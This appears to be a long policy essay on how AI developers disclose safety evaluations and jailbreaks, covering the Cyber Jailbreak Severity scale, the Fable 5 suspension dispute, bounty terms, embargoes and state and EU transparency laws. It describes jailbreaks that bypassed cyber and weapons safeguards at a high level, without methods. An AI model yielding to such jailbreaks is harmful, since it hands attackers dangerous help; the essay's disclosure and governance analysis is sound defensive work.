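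The exchange does not include university researchers, small non-profits, or the foreign companies behind many open-weight models. If a member finds a jailbreak that also works on Qwen or Kimi, the agreement provides no way to report it to the people who could improve the next version. Leaving out foreign organizations can also hurt members. AISI, which is British, found the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and it could test them because OpenAI chose to cooperate.

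A trusted group could publish its conditions for entry and give reasons when it turns somebody down, so that a refused researcher at least knows what to change. MLCommons, which promises access to "trusted researchers", could do the same. Supervised access would also make it less risky to admit somebody unknown, because a student who can send logged queries to a classifier for two weeks is a much smaller risk than one with a copy of it. The group could then admit people for a particular task instead of deciding whether to trust them with everything.

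The other remedy is to let someone else run the group. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a plan that an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations put forward in August 2026. Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and no single vendor could control the findings. The exchange might also publish tests and detection rules, which would help non-members. So far the plan is a draft and covers incidents, not evaluation results, but its rule against control by a single vendor would suit a network for evaluations just as well.

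### Developers that classify their own bad news

Suppose the developer in the sorting example retrains its classifier and the success rate rises from 3% to 30%. It published the first figure but decides that the second is too sensitive to publish. It might be right, since a rate of 30% could attract attackers, but an outsider has no way to tell whether it is withholding the figure for that reason or out of embarrassment.

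Developers have kept wide discretion over such decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one company's policy of informing the government when a model reaches a critical capability, and notes that the company decides what to share and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

One remedy is to make authors give something up in exchange for secrecy. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes this for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim, the evidence for it and the tier they want. Publication would be the default. If publication would create a material risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors would review the evidence instead, and the public would get a summary, the reasons for each omission and a statement of what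 the reviewers examined. Authors could still mention a claim in the most restricted tier, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate.

That last rule removes the main benefit of hiding a bad result. A developer may keep its evidence private, but then it can't ask anyone to rely on it. Reviewers could also overrule the authors' choice of tier, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to an appeal. But developers announce most of their results in system cards, which no conference reviews, so the proposal would have limited reach.

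Embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company, could cover those. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) limits what the company may remove from the evaluators' public report. The limits resemble a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to let a developer remove material that is sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons, or that belongs to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Someone has to enforce this rule, because nearly any unfavourable finding about a safeguard has some bearing on security. The evaluators are well placed to enforce it because they have seen the full version. If they can say publicly that they disagree with a deletion, without revealing what was deleted, the developer has a reason to be careful about what it removes.

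The simplest precaution is to choose the tiers before anyone knows the results. Failure-First asks researchers to record their disclosure plan before an experiment begins, and a developer could do the same. If it had committed in writing to publishing the success rate whatever it was, and then withheld a rate of 30%, it would have to explain publicly why it would have published 3%. Sometimes it will have a good explanation, because a test can reveal a danger that nobody expected, but the record would still show that it had changed its plan.

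### What silence reveals

Suppose a developer tests a model in five areas and publishes full results for four, but only an overall risk level for biology. Even without the details, any careful reader will suspect that the biology result was bad. The Forum's advice could easily lead to such a report, since it allows more detail when a model lacks an ability and less when it has crossed a threshold.

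Suppose one result in five is bad. If the developer publishes every good result in full and no bad ones, a missing result is certain to be bad. If it also withholds a random half of the good results, the chance that a missing result is bad falls to one in three (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4)). If it reports every area in the same amount of detail, readers learn nothing from the format, and the chance that any given result is bad stays at one in five.

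*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests that researchers who withhold something should say so at once, give the reason and release the material when the risk has fallen. It compares this with drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and side effects. Listing restrictions on a public register helps with accountability because it makes them harder to forget. But if a developer registers a restriction only when a result is bad, attackers can read the register as a list of weaknesses.

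The developer would have to decide before testing which kinds of detail to restrict, and restrict the same kinds in all five areas. It might then publish each area's success rate, hours of testing and limitations, and put every rubric and attack family in a restricted annex. A very bad success rate would still stand out, but that risk comes from publishing the rates, which customers need.

With uniform reports, developers would publish good results in less detail than they safely could, whereas some of the Forum's experts wanted more detail for claims that a model lacks an ability. Outside reviewers could partly make up for this by checking the full evidence in all five areas and publishing one statement about each. The developer could then release the annexes together on a fixed date, late enough for it to have repaired whatever the tests found. There may be no such date for an open-weight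 model, but withholding its results also gives less protection.

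## Grading, reporting and publishing a newly found weakness

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, in what order and when. Software security has a standard practice for this, coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a weakness and tells the public after a delay. For an AI safeguard, the steps would be:

1. Confirm that the weakness is real, and record how often it works.
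2. Grade its severity.
3. Notify every vendor whose model has it.
4. Agree an embargo, the delay between the private report and publication.
5. Give the vendors time to fix it.
6. Re-test the repaired safeguards.
7. Publish.

AI developers have no agreed way to grade a jailbreak, and many have no way to receive a report of one. In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of a single jailbreak took a commercial model offline for nearly three weeks.

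### Confirming the weakness

A chatbot's answers vary, so one success proves little. The finder should repeat the jailbreak and also send the same requests without it. If the model answers the plain requests too, the jailbreak hasn't bypassed anything. The report to the vendor should give counts as well as percentages. A jailbreak that worked once in 20 attempts has a measured success rate of 5%, but its 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 24%, and a vendor would respond very differently to those two rates. The report should also give the model's version and the test date, because a developer can change a hosted model overnight.

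Once the safeguard has clearly failed, collecting more harmful answers adds danger but little evidence. The finder's time is better spent trying the jailbreak on other companies' models, where their terms allow it, to learn which other companies need to be told.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations its most capable models for defensive security work. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

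An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or models can do the same | It gives expert-level help that could have severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
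| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

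A jailbreak can help experienced hackers a great deal and still be hard to use, because capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in prompting language models.

A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which assessors may not lower but may raise, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another that is still unfixed. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a harmless database-attack example like those in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

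Anthropic also uses Log4Shell as an example. This was a real flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. But if the jailbreak found only that one flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, and the total might have been misleadingly low. Assessors could then have raised the level, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely deployed software as one reason to do so.

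Suppose somebody jailbreaks a current model and uses it to find Log4Shell. Every scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak adds no capability and gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but attackers now have better tools than they had in 2021.

A grade therefore has to be dated and revised. It can also fall when the safeguard hasn't changed. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, jailbreaks of the first model add much less to what attackers can do.

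### How publication changes the grade

A difficult jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. If the reporter publishes it, that score rises to the maximum, and the higher total may move the jailbreak up a level. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 even if it is published.

This is reasonable, since more people can use a published jailbreak. But it means a grade given before publication can't by itself justify publishing. The finder should grade the jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if it were already public. The first grade helps the vendor decide how quickly to act, and the second indicates how bad it would be to publish the technique before there is a fix.

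If a vendor handles reports in order of severity, a finder who keeps quiet about a weakness may wait longer for a repair than one who talks, which would give finders a reason to talk. The vendor could avoid this by using the second grade to set its repair deadline.

The draft doesn't make clear how to score an easy jailbreak that its finder keeps confidential. It could get the full score because others would find it quickly, or zero because the finder hasn't told anyone. The full score makes more sense, since others can still find the jailbreak on their own.

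### Other scales, and who does the scoring

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends grading a jailbreak on a different set of axes: its universality, its depth, what it unlocks and how far it could spread. Depth has no equivalent among the CJS axes. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that keeps working through a long conversation or while an agent carries out a task.

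The bounty programme 0DIN uses a formula instead. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10, with 25% of the score for the share of tested vendors it affects and 15% for the share of tested models. The rest depends on how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that affects all five tested vendors gets two points more than one that affects a single vendor (10 × 0.25 × 0.8). On the CJS scale, the same spread could lower the score if an assessor counted the other vendors' jailbroken models among the tools attackers already have. Publication doesn't affect 0DIN's score.

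The same jailbreak could look urgent on one scale and minor on another, and vendors have a reason to prefer the one that rates their weaknesses as less severe. In Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security practitioner argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will have trouble gaining credibility. He would rather an independent body ran it, such as the security organisation OWASP, though he is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project.

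He also draws on two decades of experience with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but doesn't account for whether attackers are using it or what the affected system does. A US directive has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a method that considers more of the circumstances. Circumstances matter for jailbreaks too, since the same jailbreak is much more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. A developer can account for some of them by checking its logs for signs that anyone is already using the jailbreak.

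### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was publicly available with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury Secretary. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't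 share details of those discussions.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes, in a 1 p.m. call, to take both models down, with no explanation of the threat. Early that evening, the government issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

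Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a narrow jailbreak that had been used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them too. It had received only verbal evidence from the government, but had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access.

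Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had obtained the kind of help that software defenders need from any AI model. Anthropic gave her the report, but she says in an article quoted by Willison (2026) that the company isn't paying her.

Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the jailbreak provided no capability gain and would be graded CJS-0.

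But Anthropic's first statement didn't mention the exploit code. Exploit development is on Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should block, which was published with the draft scale. So the safeguard seems to have let through something it was meant to block, even if attackers gained nothing from this. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and is leading work on a scale that makes such comparisons decisive.

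Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this in its post.

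The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked closely with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

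### What earlier publication would have changed

Much of the dispute was about whether other models could do the same thing, which outsiders could have checked. Amazon could have published the list of vulnerabilities and withheld the jailbreak. If the flaws were already known, as Anthropic said, the list would have helped attackers very little. Researchers could then have asked GPT-5.5 to find the same flaws, which by Anthropic's account wouldn't have required a jailbreak.

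That would have tested the capability gain but not the breadth. Testers would have needed the technique itself to find out whether it could also extract something much worse from Fable 5. A small group from CAISI, Amazon and Anthropic could have run that test in private.

Even so, publication would probably have come too late to prevent the order. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the government's letter, and few outsiders could have produced a careful comparison in that time. Publication might have shortened the suspension. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a new classifier and promised closer cooperation, and it isn't clear how much the comparison with other models mattered.

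Publishing the technique on 11 June would have been much riskier. If the government was right about how serious it was, attackers could have used it before anyone had a fix. Sending the full evidence to Anthropic that evening would have carried almost none of this risk. Neither Axios nor Anthropic reports that Amazon did so before it called the government.

General openness about jailbreaks didn't help much either. CNAS notes that Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 had already disclosed a jailbreak by AISI. AISI had developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Officials could have known from the start that Fable 5 could be jailbroken, but they had no agreed way to judge whether the next jailbreak was worse.

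### Where a finder can report

In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *From bugs to bypasses*, guidance on adapting software disclosure to AI. According to Professional Security, it covers bounty programmes and disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses. In software security, a bounty programme pays for valid reports, while a disclosure programme accepts them without payment. The agencies drew partly on AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming competition.

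Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises guidance that advises developers to define clearly what they want people to find, and to deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique identifier. The agencies warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a reporting programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They leave open how to judge severity, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public the programmes should be.

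*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how far practice falls short of this. Rich Barton-Cooper is an experienced red-teamer, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the security leaderboard. They would benefit from better terms for testers, but they have direct experience of the reporting channels. The table gives their account of the main channels in August 2026. "Weapons" here means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

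| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Public programme for Fable 5 | No confidentiality agreement and no payment; the finder may tell other vendors, and may publish after coordinating the date |
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme for accepted participants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty programme for accepted participants | The confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
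| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | None stated |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | – |

A wider survey suggests that smaller companies are no better. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Vendors' acceptance rate for AI weaknesses ranged from 90% for model extraction, in which someone copies a model by querying it, to 27% for jailbreaks. The survey predates Anthropic's cyber programme.

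### Why developers ask for silence

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A report of a biological jailbreak may contain a working bypass and the dangerous answers it produced, so a careless or malicious participant could do real harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements help stop participants from publishing a weakness before it is fixed. Vetting participants also spares a developer from sorting through thousands of reports of minor problems, such as mildly rude answers, to find the few that matter.

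Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. It says that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a process built for quick software patches is unsuitable. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, the title of the later version of Piao, Li and Woods's survey (2026), describes the difficulty. A model that can explain chemistry can explain dangerous chemistry, and no patch removes one ability without affecting the other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier took less than three weeks, although it also blocked more harmless requests. The developer needs to know about a weakness even when the repair will take a year.

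Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers ignore reports partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record of a reported danger could later help someone prove negligence. This motive is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that any developer has acted on it.

None of these reasons justifies permanent silence. Once the developer has fixed a weakness, a summary that omits the prompt and harmful outputs gives attackers little help and can let the public learn how long the fix took. An unlimited confidentiality agreement may also prevent a finder from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions that allow researchers to tell governments and other affected vendors.

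Self-grading is harder to avoid, because the developer knows its safeguards best and has the logs. But the developer also pays the bounty and may be embarrassed by the weakness, so it has a reason to play down the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overrules the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

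### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who look for weaknesses in good faith and follow its rules. Jailbreak researchers also need a promise that the company won't ban their accounts, since testing a safeguard usually means sending requests that the terms of use forbid.

Safe-harbour clauses are still uncommon. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Many vendors had no policy at all, so about one vendor in five had a clause. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that if a policy excludes jailbreaks, a researcher who reports one can't be sure that the clause applies.

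Researchers have called for stronger legal protection for testers, but so far that protection depends mostly on each company's policy. A developer could improve its policy by explicitly permitting jailbreak testing, limiting how many harmful answers a tester may collect, and giving testers marked accounts that its monitors can recognise. One company's policy doesn't bind another, so a finder who tries a jailbreak on several companies' models needs protection from each of them.

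### One report to several vendors

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988, which prevents any single vendor from suppressing a finding indefinitely. It accepts reports, contacts the affected vendors, helps set an embargo and publishes an advisory after the fix.

A group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, extended this system to AI in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI weaknesses into CERT/CC's process. FLARE-AI gives a finder one place to submit a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described it in August as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part.

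One proposal, not yet carried out as of August 2026, would go further by creating an independent clearinghouse for AI jailbreaks. It would verify submitters' identities, grade every report by the same rules, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how long each model took to fix. The clearinghouse would hold many unfixed jailbreaks in one place, which creates the same risk of a leak as the Frontier Model Forum's shared repositories. It could reduce that risk by deleting the working prompts once developers have fixed and re-tested their models.

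CNAS would give a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other models, grade it and authorise its publication. Government laboratories could safely handle evidence about weapons, and their involvement might have prevented some of the confusion over Fable 5. But the NSA also gathers intelligence by exploiting weaknesses, so foreign developers might not want to report theirs to it. They would probably trust an independent body more readily. Anthropic has agreed to take part in a separate US government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, set up under an executive order of 2 June 2026, but didn't explain in its announcement whether outside researchers can send jailbreaks there.

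### Embargo, repair and re-test

Until a clearinghouse exists, the finder has to agree on a publication date with each vendor. AISI gave two companies at least six weeks before it published its automated attack in February 2026, and Failure-First's framework allows 90 days for results about a particular model. A fixed date is better than waiting for every vendor to finish its fix. If five vendors each have an independent 80% chance of fixing a jailbreak within 90 days, the chance that all five do is about 33% (0.8<sup>5</sup>). A vendor that needs longer should have to explain why, and the finder can extend the embargo on the technical details but still publish the general result.

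The finder and vendors should also agree on what would end the embargo early. If criminals start using the jailbreak, the vendors may need to warn customers at once, but they can do this without describing the method.

After the repair, the original prompt is the least informative test, because a developer can block that exact text without fixing much else. The finder or another tester should try variants and also check whether the model now refuses more harmless requests. To support a claim that a fix blocks more than 99% of attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts, all blocked, because a safeguard that let 1% through would still block all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>). This assumes that the attempts are independent, which near-copies of one prompt are not.

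The published account can then give the affected models, the dates of the report and the repair, the grade and the reasons for it, and the attack's success rates before and after the repair. If variants of the attack still work, the finder should leave out the method.

### When the vendor doesn't answer

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address xAI gives for such problems. He included redacted evidence that xAI's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. In July 2026, FAR.AI found a cheap universal jailbreak in the newer Grok 4.5. It may not have used the same weakness, but xAI's safeguards were evidently still easy to bypass.

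A finder in this position should first try another route, since the report may have gone to the wrong team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often had to rely on personal contacts, which most researchers don't have. CERT/CC, or a government institute such as AISI or CAISI, may be able to reach someone at the company. The finder should keep a record of each attempt and give the company written notice of the publication date.

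If that date passes, the finder can publish the fact that a weakness exists, the kind of harm involved and the history of the report, but not the method, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own article does. Publishing this much pressures the vendor and lets customers consider other vendors, though it also tells attackers that the model is worth trying. For an ordinary scam jailbreak, the finder might reasonably release more detail to force a fix. For a weapons jailbreak, the vendor's silence is a reason to involve a government, but it doesn't make the technique safer to publish.

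### When nobody can fix it

Nobody can repair the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, but businesses that host the model can add a filter. The finder should therefore tell the largest hosts as well as the developer, and make the embargo long enough for the hosts to add one. People who run the model privately can ignore any filter, so the working attack method may never be safe to publish.

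Some weaknesses in hosted models can't be fully repaired either. Resilient Cyber's article cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Developers can still fix a particular jailbreak, but they can expect others to remain.

If a developer can't fix a serious weakness, it can restrict the dangerous capability to customers whose identity it has checked, or withdraw the model. CNAS also recommends protecting whatever attackers are likely to target. For example, if a jailbroken model can find flaws in hospital software, the software's supplier needs to know about those flaws, and it can fix them without seeing the jailbreak.

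## Publishing what the law requires and checking what is left out

The disclosure tiers and reporting schemes described so far are voluntary, but the largest developers now also have legal duties to publish. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 requires published safety frameworks and annual audits from 2028. In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. All of these rules let developers leave out details for security reasons, so readers still have to judge what is missing.

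### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It places the strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they set danger thresholds, use outside assessors, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

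The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of this. New York requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't contain. Illinois requires machine-readable risk summaries so that outsiders can check claims more easily. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that its obligations weren't specific enough. The amendments brought it close to California's law.

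The state laws cover only catastrophic risks. A risk qualifies if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. These laws therefore don't require developers to publish ordinary tests of bias or truthfulness.

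The definition also excludes information that people could get in a similar form elsewhere, but other AI models don't count as an alternative source. If a rival's chatbot gives the same help with a weapon, the risk still counts under the law. By contrast, Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks would treat equivalent help from another model as a reason for a lower grade.

The EU's rules for the most advanced models cover more kinds of harm. Developers can comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which lists examples of harms for them to consider, including discrimination, loss of privacy, false content and major accidents. Developers who sign the Code agree to publish summaries of their safety framework and Model Reports, with a high-level account of the risks they found and the safeguards they used. But they need to do so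 only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce those risks, and they can skip the summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

### What goes only to the authorities

Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws and plan to produce only anonymised, aggregated accounts of the incidents.

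In all three states, a critical safety incident requires catastrophic harm, a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that hurts somebody, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that testers find and nobody exploits doesn't qualify, so a state agency could receive every report the law requires and never learn about a universal jailbreak.

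The EU Code goes further on stolen weights by requiring developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one is hurt. A developer's final report on any serious incident must analyse what went wrong, including any way somebody got round the safeguards. The EU's AI Office could therefore read a detailed account of a jailbreak that the public never sees.

The AI Office can also ask for detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards. The Code suggests that a developer can show a test is reproducible by securely giving the AI Office the test data, code and methods. This seems a good alternative to publication because a regulator could repeat the test without attackers getting these materials.

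Checking what is left out works only if the regulator has people who can do it. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting said the AI Office's staff were exceptional but few, and that nobody there had the job of following the latest technical developments. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### Rules for redaction

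The table compares what the four regimes allow a developer to remove and what they require in return.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to explain | Describe what kind of material is missing and why, as far as security allows | Same as California | Same as California | None in the measure on publication |
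| Keeping the full text | Five years | Five years | Five years; audit reports for as long as the model is deployed plus five years | Documentation for the AI Office, at least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with "appropriate" access |

The state laws allow only redactions that are "necessary" for one of the listed purposes. These include protecting trade secrets, which may have nothing to do with attackers, but not avoiding embarrassment. A developer may have a good case for removing a classifier's design as a trade secret, but one that removes the classifier's failure rate on the same ground should have to explain how a competitor could use it.

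The duty to explain is useful even when the explanation has to be vague. A developer can write that it removed the number of flags that triggers a ban because someone who knew the number could stay below it. Customers then learn what is missing and why, without the number being revealed. They would learn almost nothing from "Removed for safety reasons", and it is hard to see what security concern would prevent the developer from saying more.

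Five years may be too short a time to keep the unredacted text. The state laws don't say when the period begins, and a developer could delete the text while it is still selling the model. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, New York's original bill would have required a developer to keep its full safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, and to show it on request to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The amended act has neither rule, but the office that will enforce it can add publication duties by regulation and may require developers to send it their frameworks.

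California's legislature also considered stronger rules. Amendments from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded one of their own danger thresholds. The final law requires a summary of the assessment results but no separate announcement that a model has crossed a threshold. The legislature also dropped an earlier draft's requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030.

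### Omissions that need no explanation

A developer has to explain any redaction. But the transparency report needs only summaries, so a developer can often leave out an unfavorable result without redacting anything.

In the earlier example, a developer's biology classifier let through 3% of attack prompts. If the developer publishes the sentence "The attack success rate was 3%" with the number blacked out, it has to describe and justify the redaction. If it instead writes that testing "found some weaknesses, which we are addressing", readers learn less, but the rule on redactions arguably doesn't apply because nothing is blacked out.

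The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that described the successful tests and omitted a disastrous one could break this rule. But the rule doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It would be hard to prove that "some weaknesses" was an unreasonable description of a 3% rate, though the case would be much stronger for a 30% rate.

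Penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the lowest annual revenue at which a developer counts as large. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a customer or researcher who suspects an improper redaction can complain but can't sue the developer under these laws.

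Developers also face penalties if they break their own published framework. This makes their promises more credible but gives them a reason to promise less. It is much harder to show that a company broke a commitment to "appropriate testing" than to show that it stopped at 300 hours of attacks by outside testers after committing to 400.

### What an auditor could find

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the most significant difference from the laws in California and New York.

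The auditor gets the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. To prevent leaks, the developer can make auditors read documents on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking.

Under the Illinois act, the auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe. But the act's rules on redaction are in the same section as the other duties the auditor has to check. The auditor would have read the redacted text, and so should be able to conclude that a redaction wasn't necessary. No other state law gives anyone outside the company the job of checking redactions against the full text.

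But the developer publishes the auditor's report and may redact it too. The state agency and the attorney general receive the redacted copy, and if they ask to see the report, the developer may still apply the permitted redactions. Suppose an auditor writes that the company hid a 30% failure rate without good reason. The company could remove the figure, citing public safety, and the officials who enforce the law might see only that the auditor had found a problem. The company would have less excuse for removing the auditor's conclusion, because it contains nothing an attacker can use.

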